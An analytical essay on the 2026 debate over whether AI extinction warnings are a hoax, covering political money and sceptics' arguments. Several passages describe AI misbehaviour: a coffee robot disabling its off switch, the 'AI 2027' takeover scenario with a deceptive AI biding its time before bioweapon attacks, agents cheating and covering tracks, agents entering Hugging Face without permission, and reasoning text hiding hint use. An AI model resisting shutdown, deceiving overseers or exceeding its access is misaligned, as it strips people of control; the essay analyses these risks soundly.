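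Johnson himself seems to have thought that some rules were necessary. Two days before his explanation, he called for AI executives to work out safety laws with Congress, according to TMZ's *Speaker Mike Johnson Calls for A.I. Safety Laws* (2026). On 29 September Trump met industry leaders at the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety agreement. Turton (2026), in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, reports Johnson's view that the meeting would go down as one of the most historic ever held. The journalist Robert Wright, talking to the podcaster Liron Shapira, thought Trump was trying to avoid "getting run over by the doom train" and had not changed his mind.

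If Amodei's stake in a share sale is a reason to check what he says about AI, Trump's shares and donors are a reason to check what Trump says. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports a calculation by the campaign group Public Citizen that AI executives who met him in late September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC (a fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections) and other projects linked to him.

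### A "psyop" before an election

Trump's technology allies had a more elaborate theory before he began posting. David Sacks, one of the All-In hosts, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. After Coxon resigned, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop" (*I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu, 2026), short for psychological operation, a military term for manipulating what a population believes. They linked the outcry to the coming election and to growing competition from open-source AI, which would give the leading companies a reason to want limits.

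PJ Media argued for the same conclusion by pointing to how quickly events moved. Altman and Musk soon endorsed Amodei's proposal, and then Bernie Sanders, Barack Obama and Kamala Harris came out for regulation. The columnist wrote that it "seemed anything but organic", but conceded that plenty of Republicans joined in, which weakens the idea that the aim was to help Democrats. Many of these people may have responded quickly because they had already made up their minds after the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Pachocki's call for a slowdown, all of which came before Coxon resigned.

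The timing is only mildly suspicious. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterms of 3 November. America holds a federal general election every two years, so a resignation on a random date would fall within the eight weeks before one about 8% of the time. Other dates would also have looked suspicious, such as the weeks before a share sale or a vote in Congress, so the chance of resigning at a suspicious-looking time was higher than that.

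Coxon's enormous audience doesn't prove that the alarm is an organised campaign either. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* replies that no astroturf campaign, meaning a paid one disguised as a popular movement, could collect over 100 million views in a day, and jokes that if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. The argument behind the joke is decent, because the industry has far more money than Coxon and has been paying for favourable attention with poor results.

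The blogger thezvi says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current employees face pressure not to discuss extinction, so the most worried ones often resign in order to talk. A company running a fear campaign, he argues, would put them in front of cameras instead. This objection has some force, but the pressure can't be absolute, because Hubinger and Marks both confirmed Coxon's account while working for Anthropic.

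Sacks's own predictions since then fit poorly with the idea that the danger is invented. On a podcast released on 7 November, after Democrats had won Congress, he forecast a federal department that would approve or block frontier models and use that power to control speech. This would create a surveillance and censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, did campaign for an agency with the power to "block releases" of AI models and order a shutdown, but the censorship is Sacks's extrapolation. The outcome he fears depends on superintelligence arriving, which is also the first step in the argument for existential risk.

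### What would make it a conspiracy

Three features help to identify a conspiracy: the participants hide what they are doing, somebody directs them, and they know that their message is false. Donors, paid staff, shared slogans and well-timed announcements are less useful evidence, because nearly every political movement has them.

The American cigarette companies had all three. In December 1953 their chief executives met at a New York hotel and agreed on a joint public-relations campaign to answer the evidence that smoking causes cancer. For decades afterwards they told the public that the question was open, while their own scientists were telling them otherwise. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had conspired to deceive smokers. The crucial evidence was the companies' internal documents, which showed what they knew.

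A campaign is a hoax only if the people behind it know that its claims are false, which is usually the hardest thing to prove. Proof of secrecy alone is much less damning, because a donor may stay anonymous out of shyness or fear of harassment and still believe every word of the advertisements. Central direction is also normal in legitimate organisations such as trade unions.

### Who pays

Sacks is right that organised money supports the warnings. A major source is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded research on AI risk, groups that campaign about it, and training for people who want to work on it. In 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was also financing AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute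 for Public Service.

The fellowships deserve scrutiny, because a legislator with no technical background may rely heavily on whoever in the office understands AI. A funder can influence that advice without giving orders, by choosing which kind of expert to pay for. But scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and the foundation publishes its grants, so reporters can trace them.

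The spending on elections is newer. Public First, a network of political groups, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight of AI, and Anthropic is its largest known donor. Its main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Leading the Future's donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

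The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* traced most of the attacking group's money to the Leading the Future super PAC. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost the June primary, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

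| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million | Scripps News |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, $50 million together; Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million | Reuters |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | NDTV Profit |
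| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The spending is more informative. The side that warns about AI has substantial funding, and in these midterms its main network outspent its main opponent.

Counting other political donations changes the picture. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, half of it to Trump's super PAC, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Innovation Council, a group endorsed by Sacks, planned a $100 million campaign to support candidates who back Trump's AI policies. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about the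 group's donors, but it did find pages, since removed from the group's website, that used Trump's word for the warnings, describing concerns about AI safety, lost jobs and data centres' energy use as "hoaxes".

In September, Brockman withdrew his promise to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. In an internal message, which Common Dreams quotes from the *New York Times*, he said the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to anger among OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. The super PAC's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again.

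OpenAI says that Brockman donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct it. Obsolete reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, though Lehane says he has no part in its daily decisions. Obsolete also quotes a Washington strategist who says congressional offices routinely treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's.

### How the two sides fare

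The people who warn about AI mostly do so openly. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei signed their names to what they wrote, and anyone can look up Anthropic's support for Public First. The Campaign Legal Center, a non-partisan group that wants stricter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to political groups on both sides. Its 2026 publication, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, calls this "an open effort" to elect candidates who share the donors' aims. However, The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* lists Public First Action, part of the Public First network, among "dark money" groups, which spend on politics without having to disclose all their donors.

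There is also some coordination. Daniel Kokotajlo advised Coxon before he resigned, and getting more than a thousand people to sign the same letter takes organisation. But nobody seems to be in charge, and the people raising the alarm often attack one another. Kokotajlo distrusts the companies' motives, and El-Sayed wants a pause that Amodei does not. In a statement quoted by Truthout, Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", yet she believes them when they call their technology dangerous.

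There is almost no evidence for the third feature of a hoax, that the people spreading the message know it is false. Trump's posts assert deceit without offering evidence, and PJ Media infers it from speed and shared financial interests. Neither has anything like the cigarette companies' documents. The evidence about private beliefs suggests that the alarm is sincere, since Coxon says executives sound more frightened in private, and Amodei was discussing the danger before he had a company to promote. The evidence supports calling the alarm a movement with rich donors and some undisclosed money, though the movement could still be wrong about AI.

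Leading the Future's network looks more secretive. The super PAC has to name its donors, but the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that its advertisements often leave out AI and talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity. The super PAC's sister organisation, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Obsolete recounts that in May a watchdog caught Build American AI paying a contractor whose AI-generated "journalists" smeared critics of the industry. Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

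### The accusation that critics serve China

Robert Wright made the reverse charge in his May 2026 essay "AI and the New McCarthyism". The title refers to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who in the 1950s accused opponents of serving Moscow, often with little or no evidence. According to Shapira's summary, Wright accuses the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger as China's stooges. Sanders is an easy target because he has brought Chinese and American computer scientists together to warn about AI. Anyone who wants a worldwide slowdown eventually has to talk to China, which leaves them open to the same accusation.

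Some of what Wright describes is done openly, by people using their own names. Trump told his followers that China was the only one happy about the backlash, and a RedState writer asked whether AI's critics were being used in a Chinese propaganda effort. These insinuations are poorly supported. The RedState writer drew a comparison with the pandemic but gave no example of Chinese involvement. The official Chinese reaction also lends the theory little support, since *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan instead of welcoming it.

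Marketing agencies acting on behalf of Build American AI also offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. One person they approached, the journalist Taylor Lorenz, reported the offers in *Wired*. The offers show that this campaign was secret and centrally directed, but they don't establish Wright's charge, because the message Lorenz described concerned China's technology, not the loyalty of Sanders, Tegmark or Krueger.

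They also don't show that the people paying for the videos disbelieved the message. Andreessen was already arguing in his June 2023 essay that China might come to dominate AI, two years before Build American AI existed. That is evidence that he didn't invent his fear for an election, if Amodei's early statements are evidence that he didn't invent his for a share sale.

The clearest sign of deliberate falsehood on either side involves two accounts on X, one called "Doomers are dumb" and the other run by a supposed AI critic named Jonathan Doomer. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link such accounts to Leading the Future's network and report that the two began posting about AI on the same day, then argued with each other. "Doomer" said he had quit his job to warn people. He also posted a picture of an assault rifle and compared Altman to a caterpillar that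 murders insects, according to Obsolete. If Lorenz and Johnston are right about who ran the account, someone on the pro-AI side deliberately invented a frightening opponent.

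## The case that AI will not turn on humanity

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks the warnings of extinction are mistaken, and his reasons do not assume that the people giving the warnings are dishonest. He set out most of these reasons in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and instead published an open letter to Alexander in the magazine Quillette. Alexander agreed with him about debates and replied to the letter's arguments in writing.

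Alexander is a useful opponent because he has committed to specific odds and a specific scenario. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer follow-up from November, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander also co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, waits until people trust it, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker points out that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. But 2027 was their date for AI reaching human level, and they set the killing three years later.

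### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker's first objection is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and finally omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It also has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, which limits what it can know.

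An essayist in the online magazine Persuasion compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, qualities that people judge rather than measure. The essayist cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and spatial. A machine may pass the bar exam and still be unfit to practise law, because a lawyer's daily work differs from answering exam questions.

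Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that eventually a model in the series will be more intelligent than people. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues purported to prove that machines can never be larger than humans, because every object is big in some ways and small in others. A cruise ship is bigger than any person, even though it is hard to say whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one.

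People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. A model's score on that factor could therefore predict most of how it compares with other models on tests of grammar, trivia or software engineering.

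This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to machines, but a weaker answer to the rest of the objection. A common factor shows that scores rise together, but it doesn't show how far they will keep rising or what a high-scoring system can do outside a test.

The Persuasion essayist argues that nearly every process eventually stops improving, so AI cannot go on improving itself without limit. Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason why it should do so just below human level, and he reminds Pinker that earlier doubts about the next model proved wrong. The essayist's argument doesn't establish where improvement will stop. The human brain runs on about twenty watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so it is unlikely to have reached the limit of what is physically possible.

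AI is also much better at some tasks than at others, which people in the field call spikiness. Alexander accepts this too, but thinks that if AI keeps improving at every task, it will eventually pass the human level even at the ones it does worst.

Pinker's objection holds up best on the limits of knowledge. Nobody can work out how a new virus spreads just by thinking hard. Someone has to run the experiment, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. This would slow down an intelligence explosion, and it makes omniscience impossible. But the warning depends only on a system outperforming people, who also have to wait for their experiments.

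### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Pinker's view that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with the desire for dominance. In *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. Humans have both intelligence and a taste for conquest because natural selection is a competition in which our ancestors gained from beating their rivals, but engineers don't have to build AI with that taste.

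Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't supply goals, since he claims that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is a sceptic who disagrees. In a 2024 interview with *El País* she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, for example that killing all humans is wrong. She expects great intelligence to bring some decency with it. That conflicts with Pinker's view that it brings no goals at all, so a sceptic can't use both arguments, though either might be right.

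Bostrom disagrees with Pinker about what a system would do in pursuit of an ordinary goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known example is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes, and a 20% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 72%. If it first takes a moment to disable the off switch, the delay lowers the 90% to 85%, but nobody can then switch it off, so its overall chance rises to 85%. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power.

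The same reasoning applies to means other than staying in operation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also lists gathering resources, improving one's own thinking and protecting one's present goals from change. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence because very different final goals lead to the same means.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the claim that most goals favour staying switched on because it leaves more options open, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, a robot chooses between two doors. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a choice of three different outcomes. If all four outcomes are assigned values at random, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. With a thousand outcomes behind that door, the figure rises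 to 99.9%.

This reply to Pinker assumes a good deal:

- **The system cares about results in the world more than about obeying.** If the coffee robot had a strong enough preference for letting people switch it off, the sum would come out the other way.
- **It plans broadly enough to think of the switch.** A chess program loses if someone pulls the plug in the middle of a game, but it never defends the plug, because it considers only moves on the board.
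- **Resistance is cheap and likely to work.** A robot that would almost certainly fail to disable the switch, and would annoy its owner by trying, does better to hurry up with the coffee.
- **Goals picked at random tell us something about goals that come from training.** Developers reject most of the possible goals, or at least try to.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that they lean towards preserving their present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open later. They did not lean towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and Gallow concluded that his results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

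But commercial pressure makes some of these assumptions more realistic. Customers want AI agents that can work on a broad task for days and find ways around obstacles. A system with the chess program's narrow view of the world would be safe but of little use as an office assistant. Pinker is right that nobody needs to build a machine with a lust for power. It is still unclear whether persistent and resourceful pursuit of ordinary goals would have the same effect, and the mathematics can't settle the question because the answer depends on what training produces.

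### The paperclip maximiser

Pinker objects to the paperclip story partly because it assumes an AI that pursues one goal obsessively. In *Enlightenment Now* he also argued that the story contradicts itself, because its AI is intelligent enough to conquer the world but doesn't realise that the person who asked for paperclips did not want to be turned into them. He argued that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means. He also found it implausible that people clever enough to build this machine would give it control of everything without testing it.

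Language models have made this objection stronger. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the danger with King Midas, who couldn't eat because his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was taken too literally. Taking requests too literally is no longer the typical fault of AI. If you ask a current chatbot for as many paperclips as possible, it will probably respond by asking about your budget.

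The better reply is that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Most people know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because sex led to children, and they use contraception anyway. A trained AI could likewise know exactly what its developers meant and still pursue something else that training happened to reward. Greater intelligence would then help it understand its developers' wishes without making it any more motivated to fulfil them. This possibility is the second of the four steps, and Pinker's point about comprehension doesn't rule it out.

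The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more careful version of the objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the case for AI risk relies on two senses of "intelligence". The prediction of superintelligence is about general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, but the claim that an intelligent system could have any goal is about a narrower skill at finding means to an end. A generally intelligent being could also ask whether its goals were worth having, as people sometimes do.

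The objection is serious because it challenges the link between the first step and the second. But a being that examines its goals has to judge them by some standard, and a system with strange values might examine its goals at length and still approve of them. Thoughtful people examine their own values and still reach opposite conclusions about eating meat, religion and taxation.

An AI with many goals could be as dangerous as one with a single goal if none of its goals gave enough weight to people. A government that floods a valley to make a reservoir has dozens of aims, and the valley's beetles die even though none of those aims is to kill them.

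### Safeguards, and what Pinker concedes

Finally, Pinker argues that engineers build safety into what they make. In *Enlightenment Now* he borrowed Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" and simply call it building bridges. But Russell is one of the most prominent people warning about AI. He wants developers to think about safety as bridge-builders do, and he doesn't think they do yet.

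Bridges are also easier to make safe, because a bridge doesn't look for ways around its safety margins. And when one collapses, engineers can study the wreckage and build a better one, whereas Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity probably gets only one chance with a dangerous superintelligence. Pinker could answer that weaker systems will fail earlier and do less damage, so engineers will be able to learn from those failures. That is a fair answer if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Amodei believes that today's models have become good enough to study for this purpose, so he wants more time to study them.

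According to IT之家, Pinker concedes in the open letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many people driving the AI race came from the circles that had been warning about the danger.

The concession about recklessness probably weakens his argument more. His case for safeguards depends on builders testing carefully before they release anything, and he now says he misjudged how these builders behave. In the letter, he falls back on outside pressure. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he recommends careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control.

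Amodei's outside evaluators would fit that recommendation well. Alexander would presumably welcome them too, but he also wants an international agreement to slow AI down. A slowdown would be a large sacrifice if Pinker is right about the risk and a small one if Alexander is, so their disagreement over extinction still matters to policy even where they would support the same inspections.

### Capability is not the same as power

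Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case that people can stay in charge. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that AI is a tool, that people can and should keep control of it, and that its effects on society will take decades to arrive. The word "normal" isn't meant to belittle AI, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

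They reach the slow timetable by separating the invention of a method from its use. Researchers may improve a model in months, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to change how they work before they gain much from it. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from swapping steam for electricity until they redesigned whole factories around the production line.

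Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the company Epic's software for warning hospitals of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It looked good in development, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was flagging an illness that someone had already spotted. When outside researchers tested it on real patients, it missed about two-thirds of the cases.

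Their other main idea is that people worry about capability when they should worry about power. Capability is what a system can do in principle, while power is the ability to change the world, which a system gets through access to accounts, machinery, money and the authority to act. People decide how much access to give. They can limit a system to the access its job requires, record what it does, require approval before it takes an irreversible step, and install cut-offs that work without its cooperation. Long before anyone let an AI run a large factory, it would have to do well in smaller jobs, and a machine that followed orders absurdly literally would fail at those.

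But a system that was biding its time would also pass such a test. The AI in "AI 2027" behaves well until it no longer needs anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and say developers can look for it before and after release. They may be right, but the problem would be hard, because a deceptive system that was willing to wait would also build up a good record in small jobs.

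The slow timetable also doesn't fit AI companies. Hospitals adopt AI cautiously, but these companies adopt their own systems at once, and Amodei says AI already helps to build the next generation. The first organisations to give AI a lot of power may therefore be the ones that make it. AI can also gain access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they entered Hugging Face in July. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that better security, the kind of precaution they recommend, would have kept the agents out.

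### Extinction by 2030

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised the AI industry for years. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and said Coxon was well placed to describe what his colleagues believe. But Marcus sees less reason to think that people at AI companies understand the world outside their specialism. A writer in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees, and says that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields relevant to how it would happen.

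Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will any time soon. He says they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they will be eventually. Even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and couldn't be unplugged, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he finds it weak and unconvincing on this point. He thinks such writers underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. He took a similar view in 2023, when he told an interviewer that extinction didn't worry him much "because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Taipei Times, 2023).

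Killing everyone would be hard. A plague that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, scattered across islands, research stations and mountain villages. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate interference with the climate. According to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they concluded that all three require human action, and that anyone who tried would still face significant constraints. They also wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out".

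In a 2025 article for *Scientific American*, Vermeer wrote that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. The list is useful because researchers can watch for each of the four conditions.

"AI 2027" does describe a route. Its AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, so that it no longer needs human maintenance. It then releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to hunt the survivors in bunkers and submarines. The scenario covers most of Vermeer's list in only a few sentences, so Marcus could reasonably call it a plot summary.

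People who expect the worst often reply that they don't need a detailed route. A beginner playing a chess champion can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be confident that he will lose. The analogy assumes that a conflict with AI would resemble chess, where both players start with equal forces and skill decides the game. If the champion started with only a king and one pawn, the beginner would have a decent chance. Marcus's remark about war applies here, because wars depend on supplies, numbers and luck as well as cleverness. When Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, they are asking how many pieces an AI would start with.

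Marcus makes a strong case against extinction by 2030, but it is weaker for later dates. Hubinger's estimate covered the whole decade to 2036. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive at some point, and Talking Points Memo quotes him as saying that he disagrees with Coxon "around timing". An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to kill everyone. If 800,000 people survived in a world that machines controlled permanently, that would still be an existential catastrophe, even though Marcus would have been right about extinction.

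Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive than Marcus even though he rates AI's abilities higher. He has suggested that something like human-level AI may already exist. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, he called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" from science fiction and ranked it with the chance that aliens land tomorrow and decide to wipe us out. Mounk brought up agents that cheat, cover their tracks and coordinate with one another. The comparison with aliens is also flawed because companies are spending fortunes to develop AI, and nobody is doing that to bring aliens here.

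### The argument from human frailty

Some sceptics accept that AI could contribute to a catastrophe but put the danger in the people who build and use it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from statements in the press and then criticise it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he isn't a neutral referee. But they set out every premise, and readers can check the steps for themselves. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

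1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, malice or lack of foresight.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. We have good reason to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The L.A. Times columnist similarly argues that the systems that supposedly went rogue in the incidents of 2026 were still under human control, and that their handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. The columnist concludes that we should worry about the humans.

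Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the argument's conclusion follows from its premises. To find out which failings matter most, someone has to study how a takeover might happen. For example, a company can't decide how carefully to isolate its agents until it has some idea of what they could do if they escaped.

They also doubt the first premise. Several research groups, each working sensibly on its own, might publish results that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. A defender could call the lack of coordination a human failing too. But by that standard, every accident with any technology comes from human frailty if its causes are traced back far enough, and the advice amounts to "make fewer mistakes".

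Finally, they doubt whether people can overcome these failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for the same line of research, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one must be badly wrong. If experts of that standing can misjudge the problem, a plan that relies on human judgement improving is risky.

The argument is good advice about where to start, since stricter isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do. But it offers little reassurance, because even if the people who failed to isolate the agents are to blame, it still matters what the agents are inclined to do when they aren't contained.

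### Checkpoints where people could intervene

Pinker also writes in his book that anyone can imagine a malevolent computer that is all-powerful and tamperproof, and that the way to deal with it is simple: "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues treat this as the briefest form of an argument from checkpoints, in which humanity would have to make a series of bad decisions before a superintelligence could destroy it, and could stop at any of them.

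Blake Richards and colleagues gave a longer version in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity, make its chips and build its data centres, so it would have reason to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would free it from needing people, and people would have many chances to change course before they built one. They could also refuse to give AI control of weapons. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was himself warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly from malicious users.

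Having several checkpoints is less reassuring if failures at them are linked. If there are five, and people have an even, independent chance of failing at each, the chance of failing at all five is about 3%. But if one cause, such as a race between companies or an AI that hides its intentions, would defeat people at every checkpoint, the chance could be close to 50%.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. They expect it to make money on financial markets, sway people with persuasive messages, break into weapons facilities, and store copies of itself so that no one could shut them all down. Some of this argument is too easy, because they define a superintelligence as something that far exceeds people in virtually every domain, and that definition allows anyone to dismiss any obstacle by saying that it would find a way. An AI could not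 make computer chips by hacking a bank. Chips come from a small number of extremely complicated factories with suppliers all over the world, and an AI that needed those factories would also need their workers, possibly for many years.

But dependence would give an AI a reason to wait before turning on us, without making it friendly. Oxygen-producing plants are safe from us only as long as we can't get oxygen more easily another way. The AI in "AI 2027" cooperates until it has its own factories, and companies hope to automate their factories anyway to save money.

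Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. It requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. Recognising one is hard because new models have sometimes shown abilities that nobody predicted, and the tools for looking inside them can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

The Persuasion essayist thinks AI has become easier to inspect than older software, since anyone can click on a chatbot's "thinking" indicator and read its deliberations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far readers can rely on such text. They added hints about the answers to test questions and found that models that used a hint usually didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so the text is incomplete, though still worth reading.

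Agreement is hard for a different reason. No AI company adopted the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies are unlikely to hold back when more money is at stake. That inference has been a little weaker since September 2026, when Altman accepted the principle of pacing and OpenAI paused some of its training.

Not building a superintelligence would also have a downside. The Persuasion essayist argues that the usual story becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI might help to stop an asteroid or limit climate change, and a system that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine. These benefits may well be real, but they don't reduce the danger. The vaccine example also makes defence look easier than it is, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine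 and give it to billions of others.

Sceptics therefore give conflicting advice about this checkpoint. Pinker's "don't build one" implies that people should stop if they come close to building something dangerous, whereas the Persuasion essayist fears that holding AI back could deprive us of tools we need to survive.

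## The case that dismissing the risk is itself harmful

People who say that dismissing AI risk is harmful object to calling a warning a hoax, a sales pitch or science fiction without further argument. They say that this attacks the people giving the warning instead of answering their arguments, that companies can exploit it as cigarette makers exploited doubt about cancer, and that governments that wait for proof will act too late. Hardly anyone who believes the warnings considers reasoned doubt harmful, and Pinker, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all give reasons for theirs.

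### Attacking the person

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that the public and policymakers often treat talk of human-level AI as a science-fiction dream or a marketing ploy, while the industry's engineers pursue it as a serious goal. Neither label helps anyone work out whether the engineers will succeed, or what would happen if they did.

Singal calls the attack on believers' odd lifestyles the "Weirdo Argument". He discloses that he donates to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many of those believers belong to, and says this may bias him.

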